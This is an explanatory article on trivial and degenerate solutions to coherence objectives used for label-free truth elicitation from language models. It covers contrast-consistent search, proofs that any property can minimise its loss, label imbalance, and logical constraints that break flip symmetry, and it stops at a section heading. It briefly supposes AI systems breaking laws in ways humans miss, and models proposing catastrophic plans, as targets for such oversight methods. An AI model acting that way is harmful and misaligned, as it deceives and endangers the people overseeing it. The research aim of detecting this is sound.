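# Degenerate and trivial solutions to coherence objectives

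## How a labeling can be coherent and say nothing

A coherence objective scores a set of answers only by how the answers relate to one another. Computing the score doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so these objectives are used where correct answers are hard to get. Clustering programs use them to sort unlabeled items into groups. Engineers use them in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from raw data, and economists use them in peer prediction, which pays each rater according to how her reports compare with those of other raters. Since 2022, researchers have also used them on language models (programs trained to predict text) to find out which statements are true without supplying any answers.

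Answers can fit together perfectly and carry no information. If ten raters mark every item "true" without reading it, they agree completely. A trivial or degenerate solution is an optimum or near-optimum of the objective that carries no information about the items. Researchers call it collapse when a search or training run arrives at one. Other failures are harder to notice because the answers do carry information, but the user misreads it.

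### Why anyone scores answers by coherence

Classifiers are usually trained on examples that people have labeled, and a commercial chat system needs a large number of them. The chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 used nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million human preference judgements, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lists the expense of human labels among the reasons why training on human feedback can be unstable.

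Money does not help when a system performs a task better than the people who would judge it. The field of scalable oversight deals with this case. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), following Bowman and colleagues, defines scalable oversight as the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways ordinary training then goes wrong. A model trained to imitate people copies their mistakes, and a model trained on their ratings may produce errors that the raters cannot detect.

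Wen and colleagues measured the gap by asking five annotators to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. The annotators' labels were perfectly consistent, but they were correct only 60% of the time on a test sample where guessing gives 50%. A language model that learned from correct labels reached 80%. More careful judging might narrow such a gap, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) predicts that selecting and training judges, making interfaces clearer and structuring deliberation will fall short on the hardest tasks because human judgement is itself limited.

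A clear-cut question cannot have both "Yes" and "No" as its answer, so a statement and its denial must have opposite truth values. Burns and colleagues expected few other features inside a language model to behave this way, which is why they thought coherence could help identify true answers. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a more general reason. A language model has already learned regularities from a very large sample of text, and these take the place of human labels. On their account, the method succeeds to the extent that the model closely approximates the process that generates the right answers.

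*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) calls internal consistency a "powerful and measurable proxy" for a model's quality. But a proxy can differ from what it stands for, a problem philosophers met well before computer scientists did. Qiu and colleagues compare their theory with reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's account of how people revise their principles and particular judgements until they agree. They also note the worry that mutually supporting beliefs rest on circular reasoning. The blog post annotators are a modest example, since they were consistent throughout but wrong four times in ten.

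### Ten questions, twenty statements

The ten yes-no questions below show how the possible outcomes differ. Suppose someone wants the answers but does not have the answer column. The last column records whether each question's subject is cheerful or grim, which has nothing to do with the answer.

| | Question | Right answer | Mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do ripe strawberries contain sugar? | Yes | Cheerful |
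| 2 | Did Beethoven set the "Ode to Joy" to music? | Yes | Cheerful |
| 3 | Does Rio de Janeiro hold a carnival? | Yes | Cheerful |
| 4 | Did the Titanic sink? | Yes | Grim |
| 5 | Can rabies kill people? | Yes | Grim |
| 6 | Did the Black Death reach England? | Yes | Grim |
| 7 | Do kittens hatch from eggs? | No | Cheerful |
| 8 | Does a waltz have four beats to the bar? | No | Cheerful |
| 9 | Did Napoleon win the battle of Waterloo? | No | Grim |
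| 10 | Does a virus cause cholera? | No | Grim |

Each question gives two statements, one ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No", such as "Did the Titanic sink? Yes" and "Did the Titanic sink? No". The two statements form a *contrast pair*. Exactly one statement in each pair is true, so the ten questions give ten true statements and ten false ones.

A *labeling* assigns a label, here "true" or "false", to each of the twenty statements. There are 2²⁰ labelings, a little over a million, and one of them is right. A *coherence objective* scores each labeling using the statements and the labels, without the column of right answers. The labels may also be probabilities between 0 and 1.

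In work on language models, the score usually depends on a *base language model*, one trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or please raters. Qiu and colleagues use such a model to define coherence. They put the answers in some order, multiply the probability the model assigns to the first by the probability of each later answer given those before it, and take the logarithm of the product. A labeling scores well if the model can guess the rest of the answers after reading some of them. In theory the order should make no difference, but this holds only approximately for a language model, which reads its examples in sequence.

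Other objectives apply to a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes a text. The usual probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a number between 0 and 1, which can serve as the probability that the statement is true. Training a probe starts from random weights, and a search over labelings starts from random guesses. The *seed* is the number that fixes these random choices. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) trained each kind of probe with 50 seeds in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. The runs differed only in the probe's starting values, so any disagreement between them came from those values.

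### One label, one half and a swap

Two crude objectives illustrate the problem. The *guessing rule* hides each of the twenty labels in turn, guesses it from the majority of the other nineteen, and counts the correct guesses. The *adding-up rule* penalizes each pair of statements by (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)², where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that a labeling gives to the "Yes" and "No" statements, and a low total over the ten pairs is good. Nobody would use the guessing rule in practice, since it ignores the text of the statements. The adding-up rule is one part of contrast-consistent search (CCS), Burns and colleagues' method for training a probe without labels.

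Suppose that every statement gets the label "true". This *constant labeling* is perfect under the guessing rule, with twenty correct guesses out of twenty. The right labeling scores zero. When a true statement is covered, the remaining nineteen consist of nine true and ten false, so the guess is "false". When a false statement is covered, the guess is "true" for the same reason. Replacing the majority vote with a language model gives a much more sensible objective, but the weakness remains. Wen and colleagues note that giving all data points the same label inflates the predictability score in their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for labels that a language model can predict from one another.

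The adding-up rule excludes the constant labeling, because p⁺ = p⁻ = 1 gives each pair a penalty of 1, the largest possible. But assigning one half to every statement makes each pair sum to 1, so the total penalty is zero, the same as for the right labeling. The rule therefore can't distinguish the right labeling from one that gives no information about the answers.

Neither of these outcomes carries any information about the answers. The ten questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of answers. If all are equally likely beforehand, it takes ten bits to single out the right one, where a bit is the amount of information that cuts the possibilities in half. A person who has never seen the questions can write "true" twenty times, or "one half" twenty times. Neither list rules out any of the 1,024 patterns, so each provides zero bits.

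If we swap "true" and "false" throughout the correct labeling, every pair still gets one label of each kind. The guessing rule gives the same count, because it treats the two labels alike. The adding-up rule gives the same total for any probabilities, because replacing p⁺ and p⁻ by 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ only changes the sign of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1, which is then squared. This is the *flip symmetry* of the objective. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their full objective does not determine which side of the probe's output means "Yes" either.

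The swapped labeling gets zero out of ten answers right, which is worse than the constant labeling. But it correctly separates the true statements from the false ones, ten in each group, and only mixes up which group is which. That leaves two possible patterns of answers out of 1,024, so the labeling provides nine of the ten bits needed to identify the right one. One known answer supplies the last bit. For example, someone who knows that the Titanic sank can find the group containing "Did the Titanic sink? Yes", label that group true, and label the other false. With a thousand questions, only one bit would still be missing.

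Partitions are rarely perfect in practice, and the less accurate the partition, the less it matters which group is called true. If the groups match the truth on seven questions in ten, the choice of names determines whether accuracy is 70% or 30%. If they match on five in ten, accuracy is 50% either way. Swapped labels also do more harm in use than uninformative labelings do. A column of identical labels looks suspicious at a glance, but swapped labels look as varied and confident as correct ones, and if the partition is perfect, a user who acts on them is wrong every time.

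### A coherent labeling of the wrong property

The labeling in the last column of the table fails in a different way. It comes from answering "Yes" to every cheerful question and "No" to every grim one, then labeling the statements to match. Each contrast pair gets one "true" and one "false", so the adding-up penalty is zero, and the guessing rule gives the same score as for the right labeling. The labels are confident and varied, but they carry information about the mood of the question rather than the right answer. They match the right answer on five questions out of ten (numbers 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10), the average result of flipping a coin.

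Remedies for collapse do not solve this problem. A term that penalizes probabilities near one half does not affect the mood labeling, because none of its probabilities is near one half. A term that favours classes of equal size makes matters slightly worse here, since mood divides the questions five and five while the right answers divide them six and four. Using one known answer to name the groups does not help either, because five answers are correct under either naming. Two known answers might expose the mistake, because the strawberry answer is correct under one naming and the Titanic answer under the other, so no naming gets both right.

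Requiring each pair to receive opposite labels cuts the million or so labelings to 1,024, one for every way of dividing the ten questions between two groups. Farquhar and colleagues proved a corresponding result for CCS. For any yes-no property of the questions, some probe that sorts by that property attains the best possible value of the objective. They add that this does not mean training will find such a probe. What training finds depends on the model, the prompt and the optimization procedure, and they saw no principled reason to expect it to be knowledge.

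The result therefore depends largely on which property is most *salient*, that is, most prominent in the model's activations or predictions. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, name sentiment, political leaning and human beliefs as properties that may be more salient than truth. Human belief is hard to distinguish from truth using a handful of known answers, because the two coincide on most questions that people can check. They diverge on the questions for which someone wanted a label-free method in the first place. A search can also fail because the intended property is not salient. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. As they had expected, their search did no better than chance, because the model's notion of a good poem does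 not favour mentions of the sun.

### The order of work

These outcomes call for different remedies, which work best in a particular order. The designer first lists the objective's empty solutions, since these vary between objectives. On the ten questions, for example, a labeling that marks every "Yes" statement true and every "No" statement false satisfies the adding-up rule, although it amounts to answering "Yes" without reading the question.

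Next the designer adds constraints or extra terms to exclude the labelings on the list. This has to come before deciding which group means "true", because a constant labeling has only one group, and a single known answer can match it by luck. For example, labeling everything true gives the right answer about the Titanic.

Researchers need to orient each labeling, that is, choose which group means "true", before comparing runs with different seeds. If one run finds the right partition and another finds the same partition with the labels swapped, they give any statement probabilities of p and 1 − p, which average to one half. Averaging the runs before orienting them therefore produces the empty solution, in which every statement gets one half, even though both runs were good. Once the runs are oriented the same way, repeating the procedure with new seeds gives some idea of how often it collapses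 and how much its answers depend on the starting point.

However, agreement between seeds is only weak evidence that a method has found the right property, since every run may settle on mood. Detecting that requires a stress test on data where researchers withhold the right answers from the method and deliberately add a rival property, skew the classes or include questions that have no answer. Canavan and colleagues explain that this test must come before real use because people want these methods for tasks where nobody has the answers, such as catching AI systems that break the law in ways humans would not notice. In those tasks, a faulty method may show no sign of trouble until it fails catastrophically.

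## Listing the empty solutions of an objective: contrast-consistent search

A designer can find most of an objective's trivial solutions on paper, before training anything. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a good objective to learn on because its loss (the number that training minimizes) has only two terms, and ordinary algebra is enough to find every labeling that minimizes it.

### The loss and the prediction rule

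A CCS probe takes a statement's activations x, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and computes the *logit* θ·x + b, where θ is a list of weights and b, the *bias*, is a single number. The sigmoid function turns the logit into the probe's output, which is 0.5 when the logit is zero, near 1 when it is large and positive, and near 0 when it is large and negative.

As before, p⁺ and p⁻ are the outputs for the "Yes" and "No" statements of a pair. Burns and colleagues choose θ and b to minimize the average, over all pairs, of

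L = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The *consistency term*, (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)², penalizes violations of the adding-up rule from the ten questions. The *confidence term*, min(p⁺, p⁻)², is the square of the smaller output, so it is small only if the probe gives at least one of the two statements a probability near zero. Burns and colleagues added it to rule out the solution that gives every statement a probability of one half. They also interpret it as the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false.

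To answer a question, they take the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, since both should equal the probability that the answer is "Yes":

p̃ = ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)

The answer is "Yes" if p̃ is above one half, which happens exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) simplifies this condition further. A larger logit always gives a larger output, so p⁺ exceeds p⁻ exactly when θ·(x⁺ − x⁻) is positive, where x⁺ and x⁻ are the activations for the two statements. The bias cancels, so the answer depends only on the difference between the two activations. A probe can therefore answer every question correctly by ranking each true statement above its own partner, even if it doesn't put all the true statements on one side of a boundary.

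### What one pair costs

The table gives the loss for some simple outputs.

| Output on "Yes" statement | Output on "No" statement | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each term has an empty solution on its own, which the other term penalizes. The confidence term adds 0.25 to the loss of the one-half solution. Calling both statements false reduces the confidence term to 0, but raises the consistency term to 1.

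A probe that ignores its input can do better than always outputting one half. If it outputs k for every input, the loss is (2k − 1)² + k² = 5k² − 4k + 1, which has a minimum of 0.20 at k = 0.4. A training run that finishes with a loss of about 0.20 has therefore done no better than a probe with constant output.

Training does not get stuck at the constant 0.4, though. If the two outputs move apart slightly, to 0.41 and 0.39, their sum stays the same and the loss falls from 0.200 to about 0.192. Training can therefore lower the loss by using any direction in the activations along which the two halves of the pairs differ. With the consistency term alone, it could not improve on a constant output of one half, because the loss there is already zero.

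In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) examined how a linear probe could output one half for every training statement. A probe without a bias does this only if its logit is always zero, which happens when the weight vector θ is zero or orthogonal to every training activation. Such orthogonal directions always exist when there are fewer training statements than dimensions in an activation vector. A designer can rule out both cases without a confidence term by fixing the length of θ at 1 and removing the unused directions from the data.

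Schouten and Bloem tried this on the activations of Llama-2-7b, using five datasets on which CCS does well and 30 seeds for each probe. Average accuracy for ordinary CCS ranged from 87% to 100% across the datasets. The consistency term alone gave 60% to 70%, or 58% to 74% with both repairs added. The confidence term alone gave 81% to 100%. So the confidence term, which Burns and colleagues introduced to block the one-half solution, contributes more to accuracy than the consistency term, and blocking that solution is only a small part of its effect.

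Schouten and Bloem's explanation is that consistency is easy to achieve in directions where the activations hardly vary, because all the outputs there are close to one half and every pair adds up to about 1 whatever the statements mean. The confidence term pushes θ toward directions in which the activations vary a lot, and in well-made contrast pairs the difference between true and false is often among them. On this account, a designer should require the two logits of a pair to cancel to a degree that is large relative to their overall spread. Schouten and Bloem express this ratio as an eigenvalue problem, which a computer can solve exactly without random starting weights, and the resulting probes were about as accurate as CCS. Their result is a general warning that a term that excludes an empty solution also affects which of the remaining solutions training finds.

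### How many perfect labelings there are

Both terms of the loss are squares, so its lowest possible value is zero, which requires both terms to be zero. The confidence term is zero only if one of the outputs is 0, and then the consistency term is zero only if the other output is 1. Each pair therefore has exactly two answers with zero loss, 1/0 and 0/1. Nothing in the loss connects one pair to another, so n questions have 2ⁿ labelings with zero loss. Most of the datasets that Burns and colleagues used had 600 training questions, and 2⁶⁰⁰ has 181 digits.

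The result of Farquhar and colleagues about arbitrary yes-no properties, their Theorem 1, has a short proof. Let h be any property that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, and consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h on every question. The proof consists of substituting these values into the loss:

- The consistency term is (h + 1 − h − 1)² = 0.
- The confidence term is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because h is either 0 or 1 and so one of the two numbers is 0.
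- The prediction is ½(h + 1 − (1 − h)) = h.

The probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answers are simply the values of h.

The theorem covers the loss but not the limits of the probe. A sigmoid never reaches 0 or 1, and a linear probe can produce only some of the 2ⁿ patterns. For example, both statements in a pair share the mood of their question, so a direction that tracks only mood gives both the same output and a loss of at least 0.20 per pair. To sort the questions by mood with a loss near zero, the probe needs a direction along which cheerful "Yes" statements and grim "No" statements score high and the other two kinds score low. Only experiments can show whether a network's activations contain a direction of this kind. Some do, since Farquhar and colleagues trained CCS probes that sorted movie reviews by an irrelevant word placed at the end of the prompt.

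A probe's confidence doesn't show whether it has found the right pattern. Fry and colleagues used BoolQ, a dataset of yes-no questions about short passages, to train one probe on UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the input, and another on its decoder, which writes the answer. The encoder probe gave more confident outputs but was right 52% of the time, compared with 98% for the decoder probe. Fry and colleagues recommend that researchers stop treating CCS outputs as probabilities.

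### "Yes" to everything

One of the 2ⁿ perfect labelings is "Yes" to every question, with p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0. A probe can easily find it in raw activations, because the statements in one half all end in one word and those in the other half all end in another.

Burns and colleagues block this solution by preparing the data differently, without changing the loss. They subtract the mean activation of the "Yes" statements, μ⁺, from each "Yes" activation, and the mean activation of the "No" statements, μ⁻, from each "No" activation. Each half of the data then averages zero in every direction.

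It is easy to prove that this works for a linear probe. The average logit is θ·0 + b = b for both the "Yes" half and the "No" half. If the probe answered "Yes" to every question, each "Yes" statement would have a higher logit than its partner, so the "Yes" half would have a higher average. The two averages are equal, so the probe can't do this. For the same reason, it can't answer "No" to every question.

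The proof covers only linear probes, and only on the data used to compute the means. The two halves can still differ after their means are subtracted, for example in how widely each is spread, and a nonlinear probe could use such differences to tell them apart. The proof also doesn't rule out unbalanced answers. The gaps between paired logits must sum to zero, but a probe could still answer "Yes" to 99 questions out of 100 if the gap on the last one were as large as the other 99 combined.

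A correct labeling has to satisfy the same condition, which is a problem when 99% of the right answers are "Yes". Suppose that true statements sit at +1 and false ones at −1 along some direction in the activations, so that the members of each pair are 2 apart. The "Yes" half then contains 99 true statements for every false one, and its mean is 0.98. Subtracting the mean of each half moves the true statements in the "Yes" half to 0.02 and the false statements in the "No" half to −0.02. The gap shrinks from 2 to 0.04 for 99 pairs out of 100 and grows to 3.96 for the remaining pair. The order within each pair is still correct in this noise-free example, but variation of more than a few hundredths can reverse it. If all the answers are "Yes", the gap is zero and the direction no longer separates true from false. In general, the gap for a "Yes" question is 4(1 − s), where s is the share of questions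 whose answer is "Yes", so it is 1.6 for the ten questions in the earlier table.

The post *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* makes this argument and tests it by discarding examples from some of the original datasets to unbalance the answers. On IMDB, where the task is to classify movie reviews as positive or negative, accuracy falls considerably once the split reaches 20/80. On RTE, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the fall is milder and becomes considerable at 10/90. Some datasets are surprisingly robust, so the arithmetic above exaggerates the damage in practice. Imbalance is most worrying when the interesting answer is rare. For example, the post considers asking whether each plan a model proposes would be catastrophic for humanity, where the answer should nearly always be "No". A user can't confirm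 that a dataset is balanced without knowing the answers, so requiring balance brings back some of the dependence on labels that CCS was meant to avoid.

### Flipping every answer, or only some

Changing the sign of θ and b turns every output p into 1 − p and reverses every answer. The consistency term doesn't change, as the earlier section showed. The confidence term stays the same only if the two outputs add up to 1, in which case p⁺ and p⁻ swap values and the smaller value is unchanged.

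Real probes satisfy this only roughly. Outputs of 0.8 and 0.1 cost 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The reversed outputs, 0.2 and 0.9, cost 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The difference arises because the confidence term checks whether an output is near 0 and ignores whether one is near 1. The same quirk explains why a constant output of 0.4 costs 0.20 but a constant output of 0.6 costs 0.40. Farquhar and colleagues see no reason to want this bias toward low outputs, and they replace the confidence term with

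min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

With this change, the flip symmetry is exact: the outputs 0.8/0.1 and 0.2/0.9 both have a loss of 0.02, and the constants 0.4 and 0.6 both have a loss of 0.20. Removing the original bias does no harm, because it was unrelated to which statements are true and so couldn't have helped to choose between the two namings. Burns and colleagues reported whichever naming gave the higher accuracy, and they sketched a way to choose without labels by joining statements with "and" or "or".

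Since the loss doesn't connect one question to another, a probe's outputs can also be flipped for a single question. Farquhar and colleagues use this in their Theorem 2 to turn any probe into one that has the same loss and gives any desired list of answers. Wherever the probe doesn't already give the desired answer, they replace each of its two outputs by one minus that output. The quantity squared in the consistency term only changes sign, and the corrected confidence term is still the minimum of the same four numbers, so the loss is unchanged. The prediction p̃ becomes 1 − p̃, which reverses the answer (leaving aside exact ties at one half).

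Theorem 1 covers only perfect probes, whose outputs are exactly 0 and 1. Theorem 2 covers the imperfect probes that people train in practice, whatever loss they reach. If a run ends at a loss of 0.02, then for every possible list of answers there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss, so a low loss alone is no evidence for the answers the run produced. In a summary of the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues considered it more than 95% likely that CCS would not directly help with putting alignment strategies into practice, and 70% likely that the same was true of the wider class of unsupervised consistency methods.

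### The 2022 results and the role of contrast pairs

The theorems do not establish how well the method works on ordinary data. Burns and colleagues tested it on six language models, including T5, GPT-J and DeBERTa, and on ten datasets covering tasks from sentiment and topic classification to story completion and common-sense reasoning. They balanced the answers in every dataset, drew 1,000 examples from each (500 from the smallest) and trained on 60% of them. They trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss.

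CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 62.8% for the models' own answers and 67.2% for those answers after calibration, which here means moving the threshold until half the answers fall on each side. A supervised probe, trained on the same activations with the correct labels, reached 83.7%. These averages exclude T0, which had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat the calibrated answers on four of the remaining five models and was about two points less accurate on RoBERTa. Balanced data suited both methods, because calibration assumes a 50/50 split and subtracting the means effectively does too.

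Burns and colleagues also tried to separate what a model outputs from what its activations contain. They put absurdly wrong answers at the start of the prompt, which lowered the calibrated accuracy of UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS stayed about the same, going from 82.1% to 83.8%. They caution that correct answers in the prompt had a similar effect on the model, so it may have been reacting to an unfamiliar kind of prompt rather than imitating falsehoods.

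The same paper contains evidence that the loss matters less than it seems to. Burns and colleagues ran two simpler methods on the differences x⁺ − x⁻, after subtracting the means. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, was right 69.2% of the time. A search for a direction along which the differences form two clusters reached 69.8%. Scott Emmons argued from these figures in 2023 that contrast pairs account for most of CCS's performance. Farquhar and colleagues cite his argument, put PCA at about 97 to 98% of the effectiveness of CCS, and largely agree, based on their own experiments. That percentage slightly overstates PCA's share because guessing already gives 50%. Above that baseline, PCA gains 19.2 points and CCS gains 21.2, so PCA gets about 91% of the improvement.

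PCA favours much the same directions as CCS, although it has no explicit term for confidence or consistency. It maximizes the average of (u − v)² over the pairs, where u and v are the two logits of a pair. This square expands to u² + v² − 2uv. The part u² + v² is large when both logits are far from zero (confidence), and −2uv is positive when they have opposite signs (consistency).

Fry and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with new loss functions. Over five datasets and the activations of three models, CCS averaged 71% accuracy and PCA 73%. Their own loss averaged 76%, but they used labels to tune it. Probes with random weights averaged 64%, which shows how much a prompt format and a pair of opposite answers can achieve without any objective. Fry and colleagues attribute the success of CCS to the paired data and consider the exact form of the loss inessential.

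Later experiments by Schouten and Bloem limit this conclusion. When they read the activations at the answer word itself, PCA matched CCS on five datasets. When they read them at the full stop that follows, PCA fell to between 51% and 56% on three of the five, while the median CCS run scored between 92% and 98%. At that position, the largest difference between the two halves of a pair is apparently something other than truth, so PCA finds that instead. However, they trace the datasets where CCS is unreliable to pairs that fail to isolate a single feature, which supports Emmons. Good pairs seem to be necessary for all these methods, and the objective matters most when truth is not the largest difference within the pairs.

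### A checklist for any objective

A designer can carry out the following steps on paper for any coherence objective.

1. Give every item the same output, k. Write the score as a function of k and find its best value. A run that ends near that score has probably learned nothing.
2. Delete each term of the objective in turn and find what the remaining terms allow.
3. Take the smallest group of items that the objective scores together, and find every set of outputs with the best possible score. Then count the combinations for n groups.
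4. List the answers that someone could give without reading the items, using only their wording, order or format. Check each against the objective and against the way the data are prepared.
5. For each remedy, write down what it assumes about the data, and work out what happens if 99% of the items belong to one class.
6. Rename the classes throughout and see whether the score changes. Then rename them for one item only.
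7. Find out which of the surviving solutions the classifier can produce. Include the cases where all its weights are zero and where it uses directions in which the training data do not vary.

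## Choosing logical constraints that exclude constant labelings and break the flip

Contrast-consistent search relies on the logical fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Other logical facts can also serve as constraints, and a designer can impose them without knowing any answers. For example, paraphrases have the same truth value, two different answers to a sum can't both be right, and "A and B" is true only if A and B are both true. But a valid constraint may still allow a constant labeling, or may allow the flip of every labeling it allows. A designer can check for both problems by hand in a few minutes.

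### Two tests

Each constraint allows a list of labelings for the statements it connects, with T for true and F for false. For a statement and its denial, the list is TF and FT. A constraint passes the *constant test* if its list contains neither the all-true nor the all-false labeling. It passes the *flip test* if swapping T and F in every entry gives at least one labeling that is not on the list. Negation passes the constant test but fails the flip test, because the swap turns TF into FT and FT into TF.

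Both properties have names in the study of *Boolean constraint satisfaction*, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of constraints. Thomas Schaefer began this study in 1978. A constraint is *0-valid* if it allows the all-false labeling, *1-valid* if it allows the all-true labeling, and *complementive* if it allows the flip of every labeling it allows. *On generating all solutions of generalized satisfiability problems* (Creignou and Hebrard, 1997) defines all three terms.

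Schaefer was interested in speed. He fixed the kinds of constraint in advance and asked how long a computer needs to decide whether some labeling satisfies a long list of them. As Böhler, Creignou and colleagues, in *Playing with Boolean Blocks, Part II*, explain his theorem, there are six fast cases, and everything else is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method. Two of the fast cases are the ones where every constraint is 0-valid or every constraint is 1-valid. The computer doesn't have to search at all there, because it can offer the constant labeling as a solution. The other four cases are:

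- Horn constraints, which include "not both" and rules such as "if A and B, then C"
- anti-Horn constraints, their mirror images
- bijunctive constraints, which break down into conditions on at most two statements each
- affine constraints, which fix whether the number of true statements in a group is odd or even

Designers of coherence objectives want to avoid the constant solution that makes Schaefer's problem easy. Creignou and Hebrard studied the problem of finding a solution other than the two constant ones. This problem is NP-complete unless all the constraints belong to a single one of the four classes in the list, even when a constant solution exists. So requiring a non-constant labeling can turn a trivial search into a hard one. The datasets in this field are rarely that hard, because their statements share few constraints.

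The table applies the two tests to the constraints designers are most likely to use. A constraint may break the flip for only some labelings, so the last column counts the allowed labelings that the flip test eliminates.

| Constraint | Allowed labelings | All-true allowed? | All-false allowed? | Labelings whose flip is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation: A, "not A" | TF, FT | No | No | 0 of 2 |
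| Paraphrase: A, A reworded | TT, FF | Yes | Yes | 0 of 2 |
| Not both true | TF, FT, FF | No | Yes | 1 of 3 (FF) |
| Exactly one of 2 | TF, FT | No | No | 0 of 2 |
| Exactly one of 3 | TFF, FTF, FFT | No | No | 3 of 3 |
| Exactly one of k, for any k above 3 | k labelings with a single T | No | No | k of k |
| Implication: if A, then B | TT, FT, FF | Yes | Yes | 1 of 3 (FT) |
| Conjunction: A, B, "A and B" | TTT, TFF, FTF, FFF | Yes | Yes | 2 of 4 (TFF, FTF) |
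| Asymmetry, ties possible: "X beats Y", "Y beats X" | TF, FT, FF | No | Yes | 1 of 3 (FF) |
| Asymmetry, no ties | TF, FT | No | No | 0 of 2 |
| Transitivity, one chain: "X beats Y", "Y beats Z", "X beats Z" | All except TTF | Yes | Yes | 1 of 7 (FFT) |
| Transitivity, every chain, no ties | All except TTF and FFT | Yes | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Paraphrase constraints are the least effective here. They help make labels stable under rewording, but they exclude neither constant labeling, because calling every statement true or every statement false satisfies them perfectly.

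"Exactly one of k" is the only constraint in the table that excludes both constant labelings and breaks every flip by itself, and it does so only with at least three options. In a multiple-choice question with four options, TFFF flips to FTTT, which has three right answers instead of one. A user who has found the correct partition can therefore identify the "true" group as the one that contains a single option from each question. This doesn't work for yes-no questions, because TF flips to FT, which also has one right answer.

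But the correct labeling also has to satisfy the constraint. An examiner who writes four options can ensure that one is right. Someone who samples four answers from a language model can't, since all four may be wrong, and then requiring one to be true would exclude the correct labeling along with the trivial ones. "Not both true" is a weaker constraint, but it holds for any two answers that contradict each other.

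### Self-dual functions

Some constraints determine one statement's label from the labels of the others. For example, the labels of A and B determine the label of "A and B". A constraint that defines C as a function f of other statements is complementive exactly when f is *self-dual*, meaning that flipping all its true-or-false inputs always flips its output. If f has two inputs, A and B, with labels a and b, the constraint allows the labeling (a, b, f(a, b)). The flip of this labeling is (not-a, not-b, not-f(a, b)), which the constraint allows only if f(not-a, not-b) = not-f(a, b).

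Negation is self-dual, since flipping A flips "not A". With two inputs, a self-dual function must give opposite outputs for TT and FF, and opposite outputs for TF and FT. That leaves two free choices, so there are four self-dual functions out of sixteen, and they are just A, B, "not A" and "not B". Any way of joining two statements that really depends on both of them therefore breaks the flip for some labels. The useful question is which labels:

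| Joined statement | Breaks the flip if A and B are in the same group? | Breaks it if they are in different groups? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | No | Yes |
| A or B | No | Yes |
| If A, then B | Yes | No |
| Exactly one of A and B is true | Yes | Yes |
| A and B are both true or both false | Yes | Yes |

In theory the last two are the best choice, because they work whatever values A and B take. But they are clumsy sentences, and a language model may handle them less reliably than a plain "and". Using "if" is also risky, because in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, and few people use the word that way.

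Joining more statements doesn't necessarily break the flip. "At least two of A, B and C are true" depends on all three statements, but majority voting is self-dual, meaning that flipping the labels of A, B and C also flips the majority. Even with thousands of such statements, every labeling would still be exactly as good as its flip.

### Why comparisons never orient

Many datasets consist of comparisons, such as "reply X is more helpful than reply Y", which have their own logical rules. If X beats Y, then Y doesn't beat X. If X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X beats Z.

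If a method labels all six comparisons among three essays and there are no ties, the labelings that obey both laws correspond to the 3! = 6 ways of ranking the essays. Reversing a ranking flips every label, and the result still obeys both laws. Each pair still has exactly one winner, and if one essay ranks above a second and the second ranks above a third, the first still ranks above the third. The six rankings therefore form three flip pairs, and n essays give n!/2 such pairs.

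The table's row for a single chain forbids TTF but allows its flip, FFT. Transitivity also excludes FFT once the designer applies it to the chain that starts from Z, because without ties FFT means that Y beats X, Z beats Y and X beats Z, which is a circle. With both excluded, the flip is intact again.

Allowing ties breaks the label flip but doesn't rule out a reversed ranking. A tied pair is labeled FF, and its flip, TT, violates asymmetry. But reversing the ranking leaves tied essays tied, and the result obeys every law that the original obeys. Adding statements such as "X is the best of the three" has the same limitation. Exactly one of the three such statements is true, so flipping the labels violates this constraint. But a judge who ranks the essays in reverse will also call the worst one the best, and her labels will be consistent. "Better" and "worse" obey the same laws, so consistency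 alone can't distinguish a ranking from its reverse, however many comparisons there are. The direction of the ranking has to come from another source, such as a comparison whose answer is known or what a language model has learned about the word "better".

### Two statements and their conjunction

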